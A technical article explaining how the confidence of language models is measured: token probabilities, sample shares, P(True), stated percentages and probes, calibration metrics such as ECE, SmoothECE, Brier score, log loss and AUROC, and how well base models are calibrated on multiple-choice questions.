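# Calibration of pre-trained language models: internal uncertainty signals, elicited confidence and what degrades calibration

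## What a language model's probabilities are and how training shapes them

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with further training. Researchers can check a model's probabilities against the facts. They call a model calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that, for example, about 70% of the answers to which it assigns 70% confidence are correct. To run this check, they must first decide which number to use as the model's confidence in an answer, and the several candidates can differ widely.

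### From text to probabilities

Models work on tokens, which are fragments of text, mostly longer than a character and shorter than a word. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 100,000 tokens. For a given context the network computes one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

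$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $\tau$ is the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution. At $\tau = 1$ the formula gives the distribution the model learned in training.

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate the effect of temperature with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the words "all", "the", "your" and "that" have logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, and softmax gives them probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. At a temperature of 0.5, the same logits give 0.59, 0.32, 0.07 and 0.02. At a temperature of 10, all four probabilities are between 0.23 and 0.27. The order of the words stays the same, but the apparent confidence in the first choice depends heavily on the temperature.

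To produce text, the software picks one token, adds it to the context and runs the network again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. If the temperature is 1 and no tokens are excluded from sampling, the share of runs that produce a given answer approaches the model's probability for that answer as the number of runs grows.

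Most answers take more than one token. Jurafsky and Martin's example is the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species*: "Charles" is the likeliest first token, and once "Charles" stands in the context, "Darwin" is the likeliest second one. The probability of a whole answer $a$ of $n$ tokens, given a prompt $q$, is the product of the token probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it:

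$$P(a \mid q) = P(a_1 \mid q) \cdot P(a_2 \mid q, a_1) \cdots P(a_n \mid q, a_1, \ldots, a_{n-1})$$

If a model gives "Charles" a probability of 0.80 and then gives "Darwin" 0.95, the probability of the whole answer is the product, 0.76. Each further token multiplies this by at most 1, so long answers score low merely because they are long. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the common remedy of taking the $n$-th root of the product, where $n$ is the number of tokens. This makes answers of different lengths comparable, but the result, a geometric mean, is no longer the probability of any event.

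A question may have one right answer but many ways to write it, and the model's probability is spread over all of them. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, give the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Taking a root of a string's probability does not correct for this. The probability of a meaning is the sum of the probabilities of every string that expresses it, and there are too many such strings to list. Kadavath and colleagues avoided the problem on multiple-choice questions by labelling the options with letters, so that each answer was a single token. For free-text answers, the sum has to be estimated by sampling.

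### How training sets the numbers

Pre-training produces a base model by teaching a network to predict text (1 to 20 trillion tokens, by Krishnamurthy's figures). At each position, the training program computes the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next in the text. In the four-word example, the loss is 0.82 if the text continues with "all" and 2.53 if it continues with "that". The loss depends on the probability itself, not just on which token the network ranked highest, and it grows without limit as the probability of the actual token approaches zero. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss, which does not directly depend on whether the text is true.

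Post-training then turns the base model into an instruct model, which follows instructions and holds conversations. Supervised fine-tuning continues with the same cross-entropy loss on instructions paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank alternative responses, and developers train a separate reward model to predict the rankings. Reinforcement learning then shifts the language model toward responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of responses without a reward model, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. For mathematics and code, developers can use reinforcement learning on answers that a program, such as a unit test, can check and reward.

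Post-training leaves the softmax unchanged but changes what its output represents. A base model's probabilities are estimates of how text continues. Reinforcement learning treats them as a policy, a rule for how often to produce each token in order to collect reward. A reward for correct answers gives the model no incentive to keep 20% on its second-best guess, although the penalty for diverging from the starting model encourages it to preserve the original probabilities. In practice, post-training usually makes calibration worse, so an instruct model's probabilities should not be read as if they came from its base model.

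### Hidden states, probes and prompts

A language model computes its logits by passing the input through a stack of layers. Each token enters as a vector, and each layer recomputes that vector using the vectors for earlier tokens. The vector at a given layer and token position is called a hidden state. Krishnamurthy describes a version of Llama-3, an open model from Meta, whose hidden states have 4,096 entries. A single matrix multiplication turns the last layer's hidden state into the logits. The logits are thus one readout of the hidden state, which training fitted to one purpose, and a hidden state may carry information that this readout leaves out.

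A probe is another readout. To build one for confidence, a researcher runs the model on many questions, records a hidden state $h$ for each, and marks each answer right or wrong. The researcher then fits weights $w$ and $b$ so that $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$ predicts the marks, where $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting the probe doesn't change the language model. If the probe works on new questions, the hidden state contains information correlated with correctness, but the model may not use that information when it writes its answer.

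The prompt can also change a model's probabilities, without any training. A few-shot prompt puts solved examples before the question. Jurafsky and Martin think these examples help mainly by demonstrating the task and the output format. For example, Kadavath and colleagues put ten solved trivia questions in the prompt, which made the models answer in a form that a string comparison could grade. Chain-of-thought is intermediate reasoning that the model writes before its final answer. It makes token probabilities harder to interpret, because the probability of the final answer is then conditional on the reasoning. A model could reach three different answers in three runs and give each a probability of 0.99, because the reasoning in each run had already determined the answer.

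### Five numbers for one answer

Kadavath and colleagues use the question "Who was the third president of the United States?" in one of their prompts. Suppose a model correctly answers "Thomas Jefferson". All the values that follow for this model are invented.

**Token probability.** The model gives "Thomas" a probability of 0.44 and then "Jefferson" 0.96, so the probability of the whole answer is 0.42, or 0.65 after correcting for length. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that this is the only one of the usual confidence signals that exists by construction; the others have to be elicited or interpreted. But it can change easily because it applies to one exact string after one exact prompt. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held the answers of five instruct models on four question sets fixed and changed only the text before them. The average length-corrected token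 score was 0.149 after the question alone and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers, which asked for a best guess and its probability. The effect was weaker in the base versions of the same models.

A model's confidence in an answer can be measured by the answer's **share of samples**. Suppose we sample 100 answers to the question at temperature 1. If 78 say Jefferson in one wording or another, 9 say James Monroe, 8 say John Adams and 5 give other names, Jefferson's share is 0.78. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) uses a second language model to group the answers by meaning, and takes the share of the most common meaning as the model's semantic confidence. The method suits questions with a single right answer. Kadavath and colleagues show why with an example from the researcher Owain Evans: "Name a composite integer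 in the range [1,100]". A model that picked integers at random would be right about three times in four, but its most common answer would have a share of only around 1%.

**P(True)** comes from a second prompt, which shows the model the question and the proposed answer with two options, (A) True and (B) False. It is the probability the model assigns to (A), here 0.88. Kadavath and colleagues also tried a version that first lists five of the model's own samples. In their example about the third US president, the samples are Monroe, Jefferson, Adams, Jefferson and Washington, and the proposed answer is Monroe.

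A **stated percentage** is a probability the model writes in its reply, such as "95%". Researchers usually call this verbalized confidence. Kim and Kang prompt the model to give its guess and the guess's probability in one reply. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) instead shows the model its own finished response and asks for a score from 0 to 100.

A probe takes the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model has written anything, and outputs a score such as 0.70. Kadavath and colleagues trained a similar predictor and named its output P(IK), for "I know". They sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, they added 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know" to the training set. They retrained the whole model along with the added readout, so P(IK) in their experiments does not show what could already be read from the original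 network's hidden states.

The last column of the table shows what happens if one of the unlucky runs produces "James Monroe" instead.

| Measure | What it estimates | What access it takes | "Thomas Jefferson" | "James Monroe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Chance that the model writes this exact string after this prompt | Token probabilities | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Share of samples | Chance that the model gives an answer with this meaning | Text only, but many runs | 0.78 | 0.09 |
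| P(True) | Chance that this proposed answer is correct | Probability of one token | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| Stated percentage | Chance that this answer is correct, in writing | Text only | 95% | 90% |
| Probe's score | Chance that the model gets this question right | Hidden states and a set of graded questions | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The 0.42 and the 0.78 are consistent because the 0.78 includes the 0.42, plus 0.36 for other ways of writing "Jefferson". The stated percentage is nearly as high for the wrong answer as for the right one, where it looks like the best number in the table. A reader who sees only the text therefore gets no warning of the error. The probe cannot distinguish the two answers because its reading was taken before either was generated.

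That last difference is one of purpose. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the chance that a given response is correct from the chance that the model will answer a question correctly when it samples an answer. For a given response, the ideal confidence is 1 if the answer is Jefferson and 0 if it is Monroe. For the question, the ideal confidence is 0.78 whichever answer the model samples. The same name can refer to measures of either chance. Kadavath and colleagues compute P(True) for a proposed answer, while Yang and colleagues use the name for a prompt that shows only the question and asks whether the model can answer it.

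Confidence measures for real models disagree at least as much as those for the invented one. Yang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on hard factual questions and compared each confidence score with the model's success rate over 100 samples. The average squared gap was 0.47 for stated confidence, 0.60 for P(True) and 0.03 for a probe, while random numbers would have scored 0.31. The probe had the advantage of being fitted to graded examples. When the researchers used graded examples to rescale the other two measures, their gaps also fell to about 0.03. The larger gaps probably came mostly from the scale of the scores, since the model seldom answered such questions correctly and any measure fitted to its results would reflect that.

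Compute and access often decide which method is used in practice. According to Yang and colleagues, a probe takes less compute than generating one token and P(True) takes about as much as one token (more if the model reasons first), while the share of samples requires many complete responses. Probes need the model's internals, so in effect they work only on open models. Token probabilities are also becoming harder to get. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, reports that Anthropic's Claude models have never returned them and that Google's Gemini stopped with version 3.1 Pro, which left OpenAI's GPT models, up to GPT-5.4, as the only leading closed family in the comparison that still did. Some researchers don't use them even when they are available. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses only stated confidence for both GPT-5.4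 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and keeps its probes for open models. Sampling can be restricted too. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, that model ignores any temperature the user sets, so a share of its samples reflects whatever temperature Anthropic has chosen.

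## What calibration means and how it is measured

Researchers test every kind of confidence measure in the same way. They collect many answers and record two things for each: a confidence score $C$ and a verdict $Y$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The scores are calibrated if

$$P(Y = 1 \mid C = c) = c$$

for every value $c$ that occurs.

Calibration is defined for sets of answers. A single answer is either right or wrong, so a score of 0.7 is off by 0.3 if the answer is right and by 0.7 if it is wrong. But if ten answers each have a score of 0.7 and seven are right, the set is perfectly calibrated, as Lane (2025) points out in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*.

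When a question has several possible answers, the model gives each a probability, and Lane distinguishes three standards for calibration. Full calibration requires the whole list of probabilities to be right together. Class-wise calibration checks each option's probabilities separately. Confidence calibration, the most common standard, checks only the top answer's probability. Suppose a model gives options A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on every question, and they are correct 60%, 10% and 30% of the time. The model is confidence-calibrated, but its probabilities for B and C are badly wrong. Confidence calibration also suits free-text answers, where semantic confidence can replace the top option's probability. Papers sometimes mix the standards. For example, Kadavath and colleagues draw their calibration curves from the probabilities of all the options but compute their summary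 number from the top answers alone.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 50 of its answers a confidence of 0.9, and 40 of these are right. It gives the other 50 a confidence of 0.6, and 30 of these are right.

A reliability diagram plots the share of correct answers against confidence, with a diagonal line for perfect calibration. The model's 0.6 answers lie on the diagonal. Its 0.9 answers lie below the diagonal, at 0.8, so the model is overconfident there. Points above the diagonal would indicate underconfidence. *Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) traces these diagrams back to tables that meteorologists were already compiling in 1920. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) helped make them standard in machine learning. It found that the neural networks of the time were poorly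 calibrated, unlike those of a decade earlier.

Most confidence scores take many different values, so researchers sort them into bins, such as 0.8 to 0.9. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, $N$ is the total, and $\text{acc}_m$ and $\text{conf}_m$ are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. In the example, half the answers have a gap of 0.1 and half have none, so the ECE is 0.05.

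ECE has no sign, so it does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore adds a measure from psychology, average confidence minus accuracy. In the example, this is 0.75 − 0.70 = 0.05, the same as the ECE. The two match because neither group is underconfident. If one group were underconfident and the other overconfident, their errors would partly cancel in the signed measure but not in ECE.

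### How bins and sample size affect the result

Errors can also cancel inside a bin, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes. Suppose 50 answers have a confidence of 0.62 and 34 are right, while another 50 have a confidence of 0.68 and 31 are right. Each group is off by 0.06. A bin from 0.6 to 0.7 contains them all, and its average confidence and accuracy are both 0.65, so the ECE is zero.

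Narrower bins hide less but contain fewer answers, and this pushes ECE up, because chance differences in either direction count as error. If a perfectly calibrated model has ten answers at 0.7, exactly seven will be right only about 27% of the time, and the average gap will be 0.11. With 100 answers in the bin, the average gap falls to about 0.04. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) shows the effect on WinoBias, a test of gender bias with 771 items. Over 100 random subsets of 50 items, the mean ECE was 0.263, with a standard deviation of 0.038. With subsets of 500, the mean was 0.240 and the standard deviation 0.008. (The larger subsets overlap heavily, so the second standard deviation is too small as a guide to what a fresh set of 500 would give.)

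Equal-width bins also fill unevenly. On a four-option question, the top answer's probability is at least 0.25, so the lowest two of ten equal-width bins are always empty. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) instead divides 1,000 questions into eleven bins with equal numbers of answers. Kadavath and colleagues also use bins with equal numbers of answers, but ten of them.

In *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, Chatterjee and Barber (2026) explain that without some assumption about how accuracy varies with confidence, no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of the true, unbinned ECE, however much data is available. If no score occurs twice, each score has only one outcome, so a run of right and wrong answers with scores near 0.7 could come from a calibrated model or from one that is always right at some of those exact scores and always wrong at others.

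Chatterjee and Barber's own measure, rankECE, does not use bins. It sorts the answers by confidence, multiplies the errors ($Y - C$) of each pair of neighbours and averages the products. In a calibrated model, the products average zero. Where confidence is too high, both errors tend to be negative, so their product tends to be positive. RankECE estimates a version of ECE that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, and on average it does not overestimate that value.

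**SmoothECE**, from Błasiok and Nakkiran, replaces the bins with a moving average:

$$\text{smECE}_\sigma = \int_0^1 \left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} K_\sigma(t, c_i)\,(y_i - c_i)\right| dt$$

The function $K_\sigma$ is a bell curve of width $\sigma$, so answers with confidence near $t$ count most. A wider curve lets more errors cancel, which can lower the result but never raise it. Błasiok and Nakkiran report the result at the width where the two are equal, so the user has no setting to adjust. In the 100-answer example, SmoothECE is 0.05, the same as ECE, because the only error is at 0.9 and nothing can cancel it.

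The measures differ more when scores lie close together. If a model is right half the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.5, its ECE is zero. If its confidence then rises to 0.501 on the right answers and falls to 0.499 on the wrong ones, the exact ECE jumps to 0.499, because every answer at 0.501 is right and every answer at 0.499 is wrong. Ten equal bins give the same jump because one of their boundaries is at 0.5, whereas nine equal bins still give zero. SmoothECE can't jump like this, because it is at most twice the square root of the distance to the nearest calibrated set of scores, as Błasiok and Nakkiran prove. That distance is at most 0.001 here, so SmoothECE is at most about 0.063.

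On ordinary data the choice of measure usually matters less. In one of Błasiok and Nakkiran's illustrations, the same predictions had an ECE of 0.161 with bins and 0.138 with smoothing. *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2026) varied the number of equal-width bins from 5 to 50 on synthetic data, which changed ECE by at most 0.02. For image classifiers, Chidambaram and colleagues (2024) found in *How Flawed Is ECE?* that binned ECE closely tracked their own smoothed version. The bins are therefore unlikely to explain a difference of 0.2 between two models, but a difference of 0.02 means little unless both models were scored with the same bins and on enough questions.

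### The Brier score and log loss

Calibration error, however well estimated, does not measure how well confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a forecaster knows only that the model in the example gets 70% of its answers right, and gives all 100 answers a confidence of 0.7. The forecaster's ECE is zero, lower than the model's 0.05, but because the scores are identical, they can't help someone who has time to check only ten answers choose which ten.

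The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

In the model's 0.9 group, each right answer adds 0.01 to the sum and each wrong answer adds 0.81. In the 0.6 group, they add 0.16 and 0.36. The total is 20.5, which makes the Brier score 0.205. The constant forecaster scores 0.21, slightly worse.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right and the forecaster reports $q$, the expected score is

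$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

which is lowest at $q = p$. ECE lacks this property. A forecaster who knew that one group of answers was 80% right and the other 60% right could report 0.7 for both, and ECE would be zero either way.

The Brier score splits into three parts, which Hebling Vieira (2026) sets out in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*. For groups $k$ in which every answer has the same confidence $c_k$,

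$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}_{\text{uncertainty}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(\bar{y}_k-\bar{y})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(c_k-\bar{y}_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}}$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the overall accuracy and $\bar{y}_k$ the accuracy in group $k$. Uncertainty depends only on how many answers are right. Resolution is larger when the groups differ more in accuracy. Reliability, despite its name, is the calibration error, so lower is better. The model's score is 0.21 − 0.01 + 0.005 = 0.205. The constant forecaster has perfect reliability and no resolution, which leaves 0.21.

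The uncertainty term is thus the Brier score of a forecaster who always reports the average, and *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) treats it as the benchmark that a useful forecast must beat. Because this term depends on how often the model is right, raw Brier scores are hard to compare across question sets. A score of 0.10 is good if the model is right half the time, since the benchmark is then 0.25, but poor if the model is right 95% of the time, since the benchmark is then under 0.05. Kadavath and colleagues encountered this problem on programming tasks, where their small models almost never wrote correct code, so a low Brier score for judging that code was easy to achieve.

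Log loss is the cross-entropy loss of pre-training, applied to right and wrong:

$$\text{Log loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[y_i \ln c_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-c_i)\bigr]$$

Log loss is also proper, but confident mistakes raise it far more than they raise the Brier score. In the example, log loss is 0.609 for the model and 0.611 for the constant forecaster. If the model gave its more confident group 0.99 instead of 0.9, its log loss would rise to 0.801 and its Brier score only to 0.218.

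Bröcker (2008) proved in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* that every strictly proper score splits into reliability and resolution in a similar way. A model can therefore lower its log loss during training by getting better at separating right answers from wrong ones, even while its calibration gets worse. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) argues for measuring calibration separately because networks already trained on proper scores were often miscalibrated.

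### AUROC, and why ranking is separate from scale

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only how well the scores rank the answers. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count half, as Prati and Johari (2026) specify in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(C^{+} > C^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(C^{+} = C^{-})$$

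The example has 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, which makes 2,100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher score in 800 pairs and the lower score in 300, and the other 1,000 are ties. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (800 + 500) / 2,100, or 0.62. The constant forecaster gives every answer the same score, so every pair is a tie and its AUROC is 0.5, the same as for random scores.

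Any strictly increasing rescaling of the scores leaves AUROC unchanged, because it preserves the order of every pair, including ties. Lowering the model's 0.9 to 0.8, for instance, removes its calibration error without affecting AUROC. Rounding the scores can change AUROC because it can create new ties. Changing the softmax temperature can also change AUROC on questions with several options, because the new probability of the top option depends on how the rest was divided among the others, so two questions can swap places in the ranking.

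The table compares four sets of scores for the same 100 answers.

| Confidence scores | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for one group, 0.6 for the other | 0.05 | 0.205 | 0.609 | 0.62 |
| 0.8 for one group, 0.6 for the other | 0 | 0.200 | 0.587 | 0.62 |
| 0.7 for every answer | 0 | 0.210 | 0.611 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 for right answers, 0.90 for wrong ones | 0.305 | 0.245 | 0.727 | 1.00 |

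The scores in the bottom row rank every correct answer above every error, so a cutoff between 0.90 and 0.95 would separate the two. But as probabilities, they do worse than a constant 0.7 on both proper scores. Calibration and discrimination are separate properties, and you can learn little about one by measuring the other.

Kadavath and colleagues' results include a case of good ranking with poor calibration. When they trained P(IK) on trivia alone and tested it on arithmetic, its AUROC was 0.93, higher than the 0.86 it reached on trivia, but its Brier score was worse, at 0.194 against 0.151. Adding arithmetic and other tasks to the training data raised the arithmetic AUROC only to 0.99 but lowered the Brier score to 0.042. Most of the improvement in Brier score probably came from better calibration.

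Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful than calibration for deployed systems, because the numbers have to mean something to users. That is fair when people have to act on the scores as they stand. But a developer with some graded answers can often rescale a good ranking into usable probabilities, whereas no rescaling can extract information from a constant score. Discrimination is therefore more informative about what a model's internal signals contain.

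### Calibration depends on the questions

Calibration is defined over a distribution of questions, and Nakkiran and colleagues stress that the result depends on which one. Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.7 on a test with 50 history questions and 50 chemistry questions, and gets 45 of the history questions and 25 of the chemistry questions right. It is perfectly calibrated over the whole test, but it is underconfident by 0.2 in history, where 90% of its answers are right, and overconfident by 0.2 in chemistry, where only 50% are.

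Measured calibration also depends on the mix of subjects in the test. If the same model takes a test with 80 chemistry questions and 20 history questions, with the same accuracy in each subject as before, it will get 58% right and be overconfident by 0.12. If it were calibrated within each subject, it would be calibrated on any mixture of the two. Lane describes a variant of the reliability diagram designed to reveal hidden groups of this kind by splitting each bin into two sets of questions whose accuracy differs as much as possible.

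Measures of discrimination can mislead in the same way. Suppose the model gave a confidence of 0.9 to every history answer and 0.5 to every chemistry answer. Its AUROC over the original test would be 0.74, because chemistry is the harder subject. Within each subject its AUROC would be only 0.5, because right and wrong answers would have the same score.

### Accuracy, honesty and willingness to abstain

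A model can be inaccurate but well calibrated if its confidence is suitably low. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) had models fill gaps in proofs and report their confidence on a five-level scale. Claude Opus 4.5 got 41% right, but its confidence at the highest level was off by only 0.05. More accurate models in the study tended to be better calibrated, though the correlation was far from perfect.

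Accuracy limits how large some calibration errors can be. Confidence can't exceed 1, so a model that is never underconfident has an ECE of at most one minus its accuracy. If a model always reports 0.99, its ECE is 0.59 when it is right 40% of the time and 0.04 when it is right 95% of the time, though its scores are equally uninformative in both cases. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns of such deceptively low values. Nakkiran and colleagues drew the limit on their plots of calibration error against accuracy. Among mostly overconfident configurations, they found little correlation between the two beyond what the limit produced.

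The same arithmetic affects comparisons between easy and hard questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* found that overconfidence grew with difficulty on a question set with four difficulty levels. A model that was equally confident at every level would show this pattern, because its overconfidence would rise by exactly as much as its accuracy fell.

Honesty is broader than calibration, and Kadavath and colleagues use the word to cover truthfulness, calibration, self-knowledge, explainability and the absence of deception. A model that wrote "70%" after every answer could be calibrated if 70% of them were right, but it would be leaving out most of the information it had if its hidden states clearly separated the right answers from the wrong ones. Another model might faithfully report an internal estimate that was wrong. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to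 Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes calibration from alignment, since a model can follow its developers' intentions and still be overconfident. The paper also uses "miscalibration" more widely, for example for a model that keeps choosing 7 when a user asks for a random number from 1 to 10. That request has no correct answer, so measures that compare confidence with correctness do not apply.

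Whether a model should abstain depends on both its confidence and the penalty for an error. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $k$ points and "I don't know" earns nothing. Answering raises the expected score if $p - k(1-p) > 0$, which means the probability $p$ of being right must exceed $k/(1+k)$. Most benchmarks set $k$ at zero, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note, so even a perfectly calibrated model would do best to guess every time. If $k$ is 3, the threshold is 0.75. The model in the 100-answer example would then answer only its 0.9 group and gain 10 points, but it would lose 20 if it answered everything. The constant forecaster would never answer and score zero. Abstaining also changes the measured calibration. On the 50 questions the model still answers, its ECE is 0.10, twice the original figure, although its confidence scores haven't changed.

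## Pre-trained models on questions with short fixed answers

The simplest test of a model's calibration uses questions with one-token answers, such as an option letter, so researchers don't have to sample repeatedly or correct for answer length. Much of the evidence that base models are calibrated comes from these tests, but the results depend heavily on how the questions are laid out.

### Early results on fine-tuned models

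Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, studied BERT and RoBERTa, two networks with 110 million parameters (trained weights) each that were pre-trained to fill in missing words in text. They trained the networks further on three tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, and picking the most likely of four continuations. For each task, they tested both networks on held-out examples from the training dataset and on a second dataset from a different source.

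ECE was between 0.018 and 0.027 on the familiar data and between 0.036 and 0.126 on the unfamiliar data. The hardest unfamiliar dataset was HellaSwag, a set of continuations designed to be difficult for such models. RoBERTa got 42% right there, with an ECE of 0.119, while a small network without pre-training got 32% right, with an ECE of 0.404. Pre-training made less difference on familiar data, where the small network had the lowest ECE of all on the first task, 0.010.

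Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) found in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* that question-answering models were not calibrated. Their main model, UnifiedQA, was a 3-billion-parameter version of Google's T5 trained further on many question sets. It got 77% right on one group of multiple-choice tests, with an ECE of 0.095, and 44% right on a harder collection, with an ECE of 0.222. Most of its probabilities were close to 0 or 1. When asked which process produces oxygen and sugar, it gave "respiration" a probability that rounds to 1.00 and the right answer, "photosynthesis", a probability that rounds to zero.

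The two papers seem to disagree, but neither tests the later claim that learning to predict text is enough to make a base model's probabilities match its accuracy, even on kinds of question it was never trained to answer. Desai and Durrett call their results "out-of-the-box" because they did not rescale the probabilities afterwards. They had already trained each network on labelled examples of the task, which by itself pushes the probabilities toward the right frequencies on similar data. UnifiedQA's overconfidence could likewise come from its question-answering training. Size may also affect base models differently. Their calibration has mostly improved with size, whereas Dan and Roth found in 2021 that smaller transformers gave more reliable predictions, according to *Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers* (2023).

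Jiang and colleagues also tested three models without the question-answering training. T5, BART and GPT-2 got only 27% to 31% right on the first group of tests, with ECEs between 0.22 and 0.25, so pre-training doesn't guarantee calibration on every model and task. But these models did little better than guessing, and the researchers scored the full text of each option instead of a letter.

### Lettered options

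Kadavath and colleagues, at Anthropic, ran the experiments that later papers usually cite for the claim. They used four base models, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters, pre-trained on 850 billion tokens. The questions came from every multiple-choice task in BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection assembled by many research groups, and from four other sets: MMLU, with exam questions in 57 subjects; TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions; QuALITY, on long reading passages; and LogiQA, on logical reasoning. Each prompt gave the question, then the options labelled (A), (B), (C) and so on, then the word "Answer:". The researchers recorded the probability the model assigned to each letter.

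In this format, the largest models' probabilities closely tracked the frequency of right answers on BIG-Bench as a whole and on the other four sets. LogiQA was hard for the models, but the larger ones were still well calibrated on it. TruthfulQA was a tougher test, because a model that imitates human text might confidently repeat human misconceptions. Larger models do worse on it in some formats, but Kadavath and colleagues did not find this decline when the prompt included the answer options.

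Calibration improved with model size in almost every comparison. It was usually good with no solved examples in the prompt and better with five. The examples came from the evaluation itself (for BIG-Bench, from the same task), so they also showed the models what the questions were like. Accuracy and ECE were not noticeably correlated across the BIG-Bench tasks.

The BIG-Bench curve pools many tasks, though, and the paper's appendix shows fairly bad calibration on several large ones. So the evidence for good calibration is much stronger over a broad mixture of questions than on any particular subject.

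### Newer base models and the effect of size

Two papers repeat the lettered test on recent open models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) uses MMLU. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses MMLU-Redux, a corrected subset of MMLU, and CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. The table gives their results for base models, with each model's size in billions of parameters after its name.

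| Base model | Questions | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 63% | 0.066 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | MMLU | 74% | 0.057 |
| Qwen3 4B | MMLU | 68% | 0.043 |
| Qwen3 30B | MMLU | 81% | 0.040 |
| Gemma 3 4B | MMLU | 49% | 0.062 |
| Gemma 3 27B | MMLU | 73% | 0.103 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU-Redux | 65% | 0.021 |
| Qwen3 8B | MMLU-Redux | 77% | 0.031 |
| Ministral 3 8B | MMLU-Redux | 76% | 0.053 |
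| Llama 3.1 8B | CommonsenseQA | 71% | 0.036 |
| Qwen3 8B | CommonsenseQA | 83% | 0.061 |
| Ministral 3 8B | CommonsenseQA | 70% | 0.135 |

Most of the calibration errors are small, and the instruct version had a higher ECE in each of these comparisons. On MMLU-Redux, the Brier scores that Kong and colleagues report are about 30% lower than a forecaster would get by always stating the model's average accuracy, so the low ECEs do not come from giving every answer the same confidence. On CommonsenseQA, the Brier scores are only 7% to 16% lower, and Ministral's ECE of 0.135 is the largest in the table.

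The trend with size is much weaker than in 2022. The larger model has a slightly lower calibration error in the Llama and Qwen families and a higher one in the Gemma family. These differences may be partly noise. All six base accuracies that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report are whole multiples of 1/285, which suggests a sample of 285 questions, five per MMLU subject. With so few questions, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of roughly 0.02 to 0.05 by chance. Qwen's results are therefore about as good as the test could show, and Gemma's reversal needs to be confirmed on a larger sample. Nakkiran and colleagues likewise found that the calibration of base models on free-text questions depended little on size.

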